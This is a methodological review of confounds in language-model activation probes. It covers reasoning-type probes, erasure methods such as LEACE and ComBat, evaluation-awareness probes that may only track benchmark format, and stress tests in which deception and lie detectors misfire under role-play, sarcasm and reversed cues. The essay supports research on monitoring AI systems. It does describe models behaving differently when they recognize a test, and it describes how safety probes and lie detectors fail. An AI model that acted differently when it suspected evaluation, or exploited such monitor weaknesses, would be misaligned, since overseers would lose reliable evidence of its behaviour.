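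Reasoning type and source are completely confounded here because no benchmark contains more than one type of reasoning. Mouse ENCODE at least had one processing batch with both species. More questions from the same benchmarks would not separate the two effects. The comparison needs data in which type and source vary separately, such as one benchmark with several types of reasoning.

The team is still right to warn that when every type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, perfect probe accuracy is not evidence that the model represents types of reasoning. This follows from the design alone, without any residualization. The residuals do not support the much stronger claim that format explains the entire separation.

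### Option counts, reasoning traces and steering

In another of the team's checks, a classifier given only the number of answer options reportedly reached 33.3% accuracy. It should have reached about 67%, because it can label all 250 two-option questions as abductive and assign the other 500 to one of the remaining types, which is right for half of them. A feature with the same value for every question would give 33.3%, so the classifier may not have received the correct option counts. Such an error would hardly affect the residuals, because the source labels already determine the number of options.

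The written reasoning provides more independent evidence. The team wrote a description of each type of reasoning, converted the descriptions and the model's responses into vectors, and matched each response to the most similar description. This matched 42.5% of responses to the intended type. The team interprets this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks.

This agreement is low but above chance. If all 750 responses counted, guessing would usually produce agreement within about 3.4 percentage points of 33.3%. The small excess could reflect differences in reasoning or only in subject matter. The low agreement is also hard to interpret, because the descriptions may be a poor measure of reasoning and the labels are imperfect. The team notes that ARC questions may require a mixture of reasoning types. If they do, a model that adapted its reasoning to each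 question would often disagree with the benchmark's label.

The team also tried to change the model's reasoning by steering, or adding a vector to its activations while it generates text. The vector was the difference between the average activations for two reasoning types, rescaled to a chosen length. On up to 15 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly, steering corrected 40.0% of the answers. Twenty random vectors of the same length corrected 31.7% on average. The reported p-value was 0.286, which corresponds to five of the 20 random vectors doing at least as well ((5 + 1)/(20 + 1)).

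With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the steering vector had to outperform all of them to pass the usual 5% threshold. With 15 questions, the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Even a clear effect would have been ambiguous, because the steering vector came from the same confounded averages and would contain any format difference as well as any reasoning difference.

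These results modestly support the idea that the model doesn't change its approach much between benchmarks. They are too weak to show that it has no separate representations of reasoning types.

### Residualization, linear erasure and ComBat

Residualization can still be a good correction when source and label overlap only partly or not at all. When source is the only nuisance variable, residualization subtracts each source's average activation from that source's activations and adds back the overall average, so the source of every corrected activation must be known.

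Linear erasure removes a property from activations so that no linear probe can predict it. LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues introduced, learns a single transformation from labelled data and can then apply it to activations without labels:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the source averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With three sources there are at most two such directions, so LEACE removes at most two of Qwen3-14B's 5,120 dimensions. In an experiment with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while an older method removed 360 and still left the parts of speech partly predictable.

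A small example from the paper shows why the rescaling matters. The first coordinate and the label are each −1 or 1 at random, and the second coordinate is their sum. Setting the second coordinate to zero erases the label but changes the activations by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which also erases the label but changes the activations by an average squared distance of only 1. The paper also proves that if the label of every activation is available, ordinary residualization is the smallest change that removes all linear information about the label.

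ComBat corrects each coordinate separately, which is natural for genes. In activations, a shift may run along a direction that involves thousands of coordinates. Separate corrections can still remove it, because a shift in any direction is made up of shifts in individual coordinates. However, ComBat deliberately pulls its estimates of these shifts towards a typical value, which leaves part of the overall shift in place.

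Suppose two sources of 250 prompts each differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 4,096 coordinates, upwards in half and downwards in the rest. The shifts then average about zero, and ComBat would leave roughly 47% of each estimated shift uncorrected. The remaining shift is small in any single coordinate, but if the noise in the coordinates were independent, the best linear probe could still separate the sources by about 3 standard deviations, an AUROC of 0.98. With 25,000 prompts per source, less than 2% of the shift would remain.

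ComBat also can't correct differences in how coordinates vary together, such as the gene correlations that changed sign between processing years in the population data. Residualization and LEACE don't remove these differences either. A neural-network probe can use them, although a linear probe can't.

| Method | What it removes | Source label needed for new activations | What it can leave behind |
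|---|---|---|---|
| Residualization | Average difference between sources | Yes | Differences in spread and correlation |
| LEACE | All linear information about the source | No | Nonlinear information about the source |
| ComBat | Estimated shift and scale in each coordinate | Yes | Part of the shift; differences in correlation |

The guarantees for residualization and LEACE apply only to the data used to fit them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that chance-level probe accuracy on those data is therefore no evidence that the correction works on new data. Estimation error can leave a detectable difference in new activations, especially when they have many dimensions and the correction was fitted on few examples.

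None of the three methods can fix the confound in the reasoning experiment. Without the reasoning labels, ComBat would treat the differences between benchmarks as batch effects and remove most of them. With the labels, the same differences could be attributed to either reasoning type or benchmark, and ComBat could not separate the two.

### When source and label partly overlap

When reasoning types and source datasets only partly overlap, erasing the source removes part of the difference between the types, and how much depends on the degree of overlap. In the earlier example with an 80/20 split, subtracting batch means shrank a true difference of 1 between the conditions to 0.64. If the two batches are two source datasets, erasing the source causes the same loss in the simplest case.

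When the two conditions have equal numbers of prompts, and so do the two sources, the fraction of the difference that remains is 1 minus the square of the imbalance. An imbalance of 0.6 leaves 0.64 of the difference, an imbalance of 0.9 leaves 0.19, and complete confounding leaves none.

He and colleagues prove more generally that if two labels are associated, a linear score that still predicts the first label cannot have equal averages across the classes of the second both overall and within each class of the first. In the example, the correction equalized the two sources' overall averages but introduced a new source difference in the opposite direction. Among prompts of the same condition, those from the second source, where condition B is more common, now score 0.6 lower.

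The team tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without one. After LEACE was used to erase information about the tube, classifiers could still detect it among images with the same diagnosis, and linear prediction of the diagnosis became less accurate. The team's alternative measures the differences related to the tube separately within each diagnosis and removes only those, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. This method is a better template for correcting activations when the researcher wants to keep the condition effect, but it requires examples from both sources in every condition.

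A correction can still be useful when the variables it tries to separate partly overlap. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, in which gender and profession were associated. Accuracy in predicting the profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the team retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, so the new classifier still treated men and women differently.

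### Corrections tested on images and text

The internal representations of medical image models often reveal which hospital produced an image. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* (Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues, 2024) applied ComBat to features that three neural networks had extracted from images of colon and stomach tumours. The AUROC for identifying the hospital from colon images fell from 0.955 to 0.506 for one network trained on tissue images, but only from 0.961 to 0.887 for a network trained on everyday photographs. Murchan and colleagues suggest that the network trained on photographs may represent hospital differences through interactions between features, which ComBat does not model.

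A third network's AUROC for predicting patients' race from colon images fell from 0.835 to 0.471 after correction, while its AUROC for a genetic feature of the tumours barely changed (0.667 to 0.669). Race, unlike the genetic feature, was strongly associated with the hospital. Murchan and colleagues infer that the model had been using the hospital to predict race. This is plausible, but the correction would also have weakened any genuine signal that correlated with the hospital, so the drop does not show how much of the original performance came from identifying the hospital.

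A fairer test uses test data in which label and hospital are unrelated. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, using six pathology models, four datasets and two ways of combining image patches. They varied the association between diagnosis and hospital in the training data from none to complete, and averaged accuracy over the whole range. ComBat lowered this accuracy in 34 of the 48 combinations, and the average change across all 48 was a loss of 0.63 percentage points. The effect ranged from a gain of 7.8 points to a loss of 8.5 and depended heavily on the dataset. Because accuracy was averaged over all levels of association, the results do not show whether the losses came mainly from the most confounded training sets.

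Other medical studies also found limited benefits from correction. In *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026), ComBat lowered the test AUROC from 0.81 to 0.72. The researchers concluded that the original features were already robust to differences between hospitals. That could explain why ComBat didn't help, but the 0.09 loss suggests that it also removed useful information. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that ComBat reduced but did not eliminate the differences between scanning sites. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) found that all 20 pathology models they tested were sensitive to technical differences between medical centres, and they reached a similar conclusion about several corrections.

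The clearest success comes from text whose sources shared content. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to erase language from vectors representing summaries of Swiss court cases. Many cases had a summary in both German and Italian, so language and content were largely separate. One model ranked the matching summary in the other language first for 17.5% of the cases before the erasure and 82.6% after it. Erasing the source also improved the grouping of bills, newspaper articles and executive orders by topic, where the topics spanned the sources.

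Fan and colleagues warn that erasure can introduce bias when content depends on the source. Erasure also needs enough examples from each source. When they tried to erase the publisher from English news articles, there were dozens of publishers, many with only a handful of articles, and erasure did not improve the search for matching articles.

If nobody recorded the source, a researcher can try to infer it. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) tests a version of LEACE that first sorts the vectors into clusters and then erases the cluster labels. This method works only if the clusters match the sources. In the reasoning experiment, three clusters that matched the benchmarks would also have matched the reasoning types, and erasing them would have returned the probe to chance performance.

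## Evaluation awareness: separating context from prompt format

In the reasoning experiment, each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so no analysis could separate type from source. Research on evaluation awareness had a similar problem, and in March 2026 a researcher tried to solve it by building the missing combinations of context and prompt format.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. It matters for safety because a model that recognizes a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test introduces the idea of testing, so researchers also look for the distinction in activations. But test prompts usually come from benchmarks, with fixed layouts and answer options, while ordinary prompts come from chat logs. A probe that separates the two kinds of prompt may therefore detect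 only the layout.

### The 2025 probe evidence

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their preferred probe from 203 questions that asked the model, in various wordings, whether it was being evaluated. They ran each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then took the difference between the two sets' average activations at the answer token. To score a new prompt, they projected every token's activation onto the resulting direction and averaged the projections.

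They tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them real user requests and half benchmark questions. It reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The team concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than just exploiting spurious correlations. The baselines show that neither length nor special characters alone explains the result, but they don't test for answer options or layout. The team also chose the best of the model's 80 layers using the same 400 prompts, so 0.816 is somewhat optimistic.

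Some of the probe's errors suggest that prompt format affected its classifications. It classified user requests as tests when they resembled benchmark exercises, such as finding the non-repeating elements in an array. The team also noticed that prompts classified as tests often contained more structured elements.

The training pairs were clean because each pair shared a question and differed only in the answer. A later study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also used matched pairs. It built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", then tested whether the probe could distinguish questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user requests in the WildChat collection. The AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7 in all six models. The paper acknowledges that the test prompts also differed in topic, style and length,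 but argues that the matched training pairs make it unlikely that surface features dominate the probe.

Even with matched training pairs, benchmark format in the test prompts changes the probe's score unless the shift it causes in the activations is orthogonal to the probe's weights, which matching does not guarantee. Comparing the probe with random directions does not rule out a format effect either, because a direction that responds to format would also outperform a random one.

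### The reported growth with model size

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method of Nguyen and colleagues to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. It measured awareness as how far the probe's AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer, so a probe that ranks the prompts backwards can score as high as one that ranks them correctly. Larger models tend to have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score. The analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, on the grounds that they might have seen benchmark data in training. For one 20-billion-parameter model, the default chat template gave a much higher score than two alternatives.

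*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no simple power law. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the test prompts, which weakens the reason for excluding Qwen.

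The best layer also moved towards the start of the network in larger models. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. The result for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests a simpler explanation, that the prompts differ in wording. The model's best layer was at a relative depth of 0.021, which is the first of its 48 layers. Manek recorded the input to each layer, and the first layer's input is just the token embeddings, before any information has passed between tokens. Averaged over a prompt, these embeddings depend only on which tokens occur and how often. If the layer numbering is as described, something close to a word count produced an AUROC of 0.754.

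### Four combinations of context and format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied context and format separately. Evaluation prompts tested a capability, while deployment prompts asked for help. Either kind could have a rigid benchmark layout or be free-form.

Two of the four cells are easy to fill. Benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Devbunova took the conversational evaluation items from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations, using the first line of each dialogue. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the deployment prompts in benchmark format by rewriting ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems. It first sorted the requests by type and rewrote only those that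 suited a benchmark format.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ordinary requests. Devbunova matched the lengths by histogram, dividing the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drawing the same number of ordinary requests from each range. This left 1,076 prompts in each of these two cells.

Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at each of ten layers. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, the usual contrast. The four-cell probe was trained on 80% of the pooled data and tested on the remaining 20%. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

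| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual dialogue lines | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by format in every cell, and results at the other reported layers were nearly the same. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ordinary requests in formal language without a benchmark layout, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so formal tone did not cause this result.

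The 94.5% figure was measured after Devbunova removed answers that DeepSeek-V3 had added to some of the rewritten requests, for example in a field marked "Answer:". With the added answers in place, the standard probe classified only 55–70% of the rewritten requests as evaluation, compared with 94–95% after their removal, so the answers had hidden part of the format effect. A likely reason is that the benchmark questions in the training data did not come with answers, so an added answer made a rewritten request look less like them. The probe read only the last token, so an answer at the end could have a large effect.

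Whether these 94.5% are errors is debatable. Devbunova labelled the rewritten requests by origin, but a request turned into a four-option question no longer reads like a request for help, so a model that took it for a test question would arguably be right.

### Why crossing the factors works

Devbunova's design uses the same logic as randomized blocks in genomics. The repeat of the Samoan study, for example, balanced the two groups across the chips. In Devbunova's design, the prompt formats correspond to the chips, so the researcher can compare the contexts within each format.

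In an invented example, evaluation context adds 1 to a score and benchmark format adds 4. Benchmark questions then score 5, rewritten requests 4, dialogue lines 1 and ordinary requests 0. The usual contrast compares benchmark questions with ordinary requests and attributes the whole difference of 5 to context. A threshold at the midpoint, 2.5, classifies the rewritten requests as evaluation and the dialogue lines as deployment, the pattern Devbunova found. Comparing the contexts within each format gives 5 − 4 = 1 and 1 − 0 = 1, the true effect of context. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so a probe trained on all four kinds of prompt may find a direction that varies with context but not with format.

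Blocking removes only the difference that the researcher blocked on. The genomics design also assigns samples to places at random, which protects against differences that nobody recorded. Devbunova could not assign context at random because it depended on where a prompt came from, so any other differences tied to a prompt's origin remained in the comparison.

### Context or four sources?

Each source of prompts occurs in only one cell of the design, so the sources are nested within the cells. The benchmark cell draws on three datasets, MuTual supplied all the free-form evaluation items, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all the requests in benchmark format. Comparing the contexts within benchmark format therefore means comparing human-made benchmarks with one model's imitations of them. Within free-form text, it means comparing MuTual with ShareGPT. The four-cell probe could have learned to recognize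 these sets of prompts without learning anything they share. A random 80/20 split could not reveal this, because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

The probe could have used prompt length as a cue, since Devbunova matched it for only two of the cells. The benchmark questions were slightly shorter than the rewritten requests, and the dialogue lines were shorter than the ordinary requests, so the evaluation prompts were shorter in both formats.

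A linear probe can easily learn an arbitrary grouping of four sources. If the sources' average activations do not all lie in one plane, a linear function can give them any four scores. If each source's prompts also cluster tightly around their average, the probe can separate any two sources from the other two.

This suggests an inexpensive check on the existing data, which is to train a probe on a grouping that has no meaning: benchmark questions and ordinary requests against dialogue lines and rewritten requests. Suppose the cells differed only by a context effect and a format effect that add up. For any linear score s, the cell averages would then satisfy

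s(benchmark questions) + s(ordinary requests) = s(dialogue lines) + s(rewritten requests)

The two groups would have the same average score, so a linear probe could not separate them reliably. High accuracy would mean the cells differ in some other way that a probe can use. In that case, 100% accuracy on the dialogue lines would no longer be impressive, although this would not prove that the four-cell probe used that difference.

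Devbunova's own tests on safety benchmarks give a more direct reason for doubt. AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. The four-cell probe classified none of the 920 requests from these benchmarks as evaluation, and Devbunova concludes that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. The requests also come close to a test on new sources, because they are largely free-form items written for evaluation, like the MuTual lines in the training data. The share classified as evaluation fell from 100% on MuTual to 0% on the new sources. The model may not have recognized the requests as tests because they imitate real misuse, but the MuTual lines are single opening lines from dialogues, which give a model even less reason to suspect a test.

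### What would settle it

Each cell needs several sources, with some held out of training to test the probe. A probe that has learned context should correctly classify a new benchmark, a new set of conversational test items and requests rewritten by a different model, while the accuracy of one that has learned individual sources should fall towards chance.

More prompts from the same sources would not help. Suppose source averages vary around the true average of their cell with a standard deviation of 1, and prompts vary around the average of their source with a standard deviation of 2. With k sources and N prompts in a cell, the variance of the cell's average is

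1/k + 4/N

The variance of a cell average is 1.004 with 1,076 prompts from one source, and would be 1.0004 with ten times as many prompts. Dividing the original 1,076 prompts among four sources lowers it to 0.254. The estimated context effect is the average of the two differences within formats, and it has the same variance as one cell average. Using four sources per cell would therefore reduce its standard error from about 1 to 0.5. With only one source per cell, we also can't estimate how much sources vary.

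DeepSeek-V3 also needs to paraphrase the original benchmark questions, so that its style appears in both contexts and can no longer distinguish them.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a design that avoids comparing benchmarks with chat logs. For some of its probes, the positive examples are points in a model's written reasoning just before it first remarks that it may be in a test. The negative examples are points before sentences of similar length and format, in reasoning that contains no such remark. This controls format closely, but the positive examples come only from cases in which the model puts its suspicion into words.

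### Several measures that disagree

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness in several ways across 37 open models. When asked whether chat transcripts came from evaluations, the best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508 on the crossed prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. They found that these two models mostly classified by format.

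The team also tested probes built from questions about being evaluated, as Nguyen and colleagues had done. These probes connect the 2025 evidence to the crossed data more directly than Devbunova's standard probe, because that probe was trained on benchmark questions and chat requests. Across ten Gemma models, the best-layer AUROC on the crossed prompts ranged from 0.631 to 0.752 and averaged 0.70. The same models averaged 0.73 on the Situational Awareness Dataset, so little of the apparent signal was lost on the crossed prompts.

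The choice of layer weakens this result. Averaged over all layers, the AUROC on the crossed prompts was only 0.51. The best layer also often differed between the two datasets, by at least 20 layers in four of the ten models. In the base version of Gemma-3-12B, for example, it moved from layer 46 to layer 2. A representation of context that persists under the control should be readable at roughly the same layer in both datasets. Choosing the layer on one dataset and testing it on the other would be fairer.

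A pooled AUROC can also be modest when the context signal is strong. In the invented example, the evaluation prompts score 5 and 1, and the deployment prompts score 4 and 0. The evaluation prompt scores higher than the deployment prompt in three of the four possible pairings, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75, even though context is perfectly separable within each format. Reporting the AUROC separately for each format would show this, although the differences between sources would remain.

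Nayan and colleagues base their strongest claim for an internal signal on another experiment, in which they trained a logistic-regression probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations for the Situational Awareness Dataset, then altered the held-out prompts. The model's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, but the probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.98. They infer that the alterations made the model's answers less accurate but left its internal distinction intact.

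But the alterations in this comparison were fixed texts added before or after every prompt. One asked for an answer in a particular data format, and the others said that the assistant was being tested. The original prompts stayed in place, so the probe may have kept using the differences between benchmark questions and user requests. The model's lower accuracy is also ambiguous, because once the model has been told that the conversation is a test, calling a user request a test is no longer clearly a mistake.

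Their intervention experiment gives mixed support. Adding the evaluation direction at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its AUROC on the chat transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while adding a random direction gave 0.685. Steering the opposite way lowered the AUROC to 0.601 with the evaluation direction and 0.608 with a random one, so the random direction reproduced about 90% of that drop.

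The team also changed the stated context while keeping the request the same, which avoids the problem of format. As a negative control, they ran identical harmless prompts through the pipeline twice, and the results differed by at most 0.0083, or one response in 120. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. These effects are much larger than the pipeline's noise. But both statements lowered compliance even though they described opposite contexts, so the average drop does not show that models behave differently in tests and in real use.

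Only one of the 15 correlations between the team's measures was significant (−0.79). Models that were better at recognizing evaluation transcripts changed their compliance less when the framing changed. Scores on the crossed prompts had almost no correlation with probe scores (0.02). The team concludes that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related capabilities, but unreliable measures would also correlate weakly. With 32 to 36 models, the study would usually miss correlations below about 0.35.

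### What each side can claim

Devbunova's results support the claim that a probe trained on benchmarks and chat logs tracked prompt format in one 8-billion-parameter model. High accuracy at distinguishing benchmarks from chat logs is therefore poor evidence of evaluation awareness. Devbunova does not claim that models lack such awareness, and the results would not support that claim. The more optimistic claim that the four-cell probe learned the underlying concept of context needs to be tested on prompts from new sources.

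Some evidence that models represent evaluation context comes from probes that never saw the benchmark-chat contrast in training and still reached about 0.7 on the crossed prompts. This is suggestive, but it depends on choosing the best layer after the fact, and those prompts have the same nested sources. The evidence that evaluation awareness grows steadily with model size is even weaker, given the trends within Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Nayan and colleagues have good reason to say that no single score should represent evaluation awareness, whether because it consists of several capabilities or because the various measures of it are poor.

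The dispute affects how researchers make tests more realistic. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a probe to guide the rewriting of test prompts to look more like real use. Because the rewriting shifted probe scores by only about 30% on average, the paper treats the changes it measured in honesty as lower bounds. That reasoning depends on the probe tracking whether the model detects a test. If the probe mainly tracks format, a larger shift in its score could mean only that the prompts look less like a benchmark, while the model still detects that the scenario is artificial.

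## How often pipeline differences produce false findings

Nobody yet knows how often pipeline differences produce false findings in activation analysis. There appears to be no census of interpretability papers, survey of replications or audit of published code that would give a rate. The closest evidence shows that probes readily learn differences between source datasets, and that some common interpretability scores depend heavily on arbitrary settings. There is much less evidence about padding, stored files and rounding.

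### Why known failures do not give a rate

Researchers who rerun an analysis with different padding and see no change have little to publish, so published checks overrepresent failures. In a hypothetical example, researchers check 100 published results for pipeline errors and 10 fail. They publish all 10 failures but only 5 of the 90 checks that found nothing. A reader sees 10 failures in 15 reported checks, or 67%, although the true rate among the checked results is 10%. If the researchers chose results that already looked suspicious, even 10% is too high for the field as a whole. Other failures may go undetected because nobody has checked most published results.

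Two projects come close to an audit, but neither measures how often published findings are false. For *Mechanist* (2026), three AI systems each tried to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers, and human experts and language models scored how reliably the systems did the work in the 48 attempts. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reran interpretability research produced by AI agents and found that the code often failed to execute. In one case, the rerun gave a correlation of 0.72 where the agent had reported 0.66.

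A successful reproduction can miss a pipeline asymmetry, because rerunning the same pipeline repeats the asymmetry. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man reproduced the original Mouse ENCODE clustering before they corrected for batch. A useful survey would draw more than 16 papers at random and rerun each one with the conditions matched. If 4 of 16 findings failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 7% to 52%.

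### Interpretability scores that depend on the pipeline

To judge whether a sparse autoencoder's features are interpretable, researchers often have one language model describe what activates each feature and another score the description. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these scores depend on four pipeline choices: the text collection, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the description, and the description's exact wording. They used autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scoring methods:

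- Simulation: the scoring model predicts how active the feature is at each token.
- Detection: it picks out the texts that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: it judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones.
- Purity: it labels texts by whether they fit the description, and the score is high if the fitting texts activate the feature most.

The team measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the choice changes, and about 0 if two scores for the same feature agree no better than scores for two different features. The team counted values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

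| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

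For simulation and purity, a feature's score on one random draw does not predict its score on another, although the draw should not matter. Under three of the four methods, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as random picks would. Low consistency between text collections is harder to interpret, because a feature for program code may really behave differently on encyclopedia articles. But simulation's ten best features also did not carry over between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text.

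The four choices together explained more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The team concludes that researchers who use one text collection and one draw can't reliably attribute a difference in scores to the autoencoders.

That conclusion seems too strong for a comparison of averages within one study, because averaging over many features reduces the noise from individual ones. The largest difference between two autoencoder types on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, which is about three standard errors with only 100 features of each type. The conclusion is much better supported for comparisons between papers. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text collection, so two papers that used different collections could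 report a difference between identical autoencoders. The variance shares are approximate, and the scoring model and layer were fixed throughout.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a similar problem in studies where a language model judges behaviour. They rescored identical responses from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on a legal dataset. The judge scored alignment from 0 to 100. When scores under 30 counted as misaligned, 26.9% of the responses were misaligned, and when a score of exactly 30 also counted, 42.0% were.

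Pipeline choices explained more than a quarter of the variance in Noël's evaluation-awareness scores, while the choice of tokens explained less than 1% in the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues. The effect of the pipeline varies widely with the setting, and neither study gives a general figure for it.

### Malicious-input probes that learned surface patterns

Stronger evidence of false findings comes from probes trained on classes from different datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, taking each class from its own dataset as earlier studies had done. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

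The probes did badly on new collections. The team trained them on seven models, using harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from one of two other sets. The probes flagged between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. A badly placed threshold could explain only some of the misses, because in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another new collection, than of the harmful ones in HarmBench.

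To find out what the probes had learned, the team used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. After GPT-4o paraphrased these to remove the typical instructional phrasing, the probes flagged 0% to 17%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process.

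The rewriting experiment is the most convincing evidence because it changes the content while keeping the structure nearly constant. The word-count result is weaker, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy using different features. GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have changed more than the instructional phrasing. The experiments show that these probes did not isolate harmfulness, but the models may still represent it in some other way.

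### Stress tests of lie and deception detectors

Gupta and colleagues tested two of Apollo's deception probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was trained on role-play dialogues and the other on instructions to complete facts honestly or deceptively. The test responses contained falsehoods or repeated someone else's lie, but the model was not trying to deceive the user, so every response a probe flagged as deceptive counted as a false positive.

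| Test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, counterfactuals, reciting a lie as an actor | 87–100% for both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction probe) |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% for both probes |

The instruction probe was more robust throughout. Only reciting triggered both probes reliably, even though paraphrasing and translating also involve a lie that someone else wrote, so the framing of the task evidently affects the results. The team warns that the results may not apply to other probes or models.

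*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered about 1,500 factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. At first, the system prompt alone predicted whether a response was true, as it does in the training data for several of the probes. The team then removed this confound by placing both answers after the character's system prompt, and many of the probes failed.

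Three further tests reversed associations that probes might have learned in training:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- Persona belief: the system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the false answer to 7 + 6 is "[11]" while the true one is "(13)".

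All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Only a new probe that the team built passed all three. Its training data included answers that conflict with instructions, so its success on the compliance test is less surprising than its success on the other two.

The tests deliberately set truth against another property, which is the worst case for a probe that relies on both, so eight failures out of eight do not mean that all lie detectors are wrong in normal use. The two studies also define failure differently. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false belief honest, while von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's false belief a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an assistant. A probe that passed one study's test would tend to fail the other's, so adding up the failures would not give a meaningful rate.

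### The dead-salmon argument

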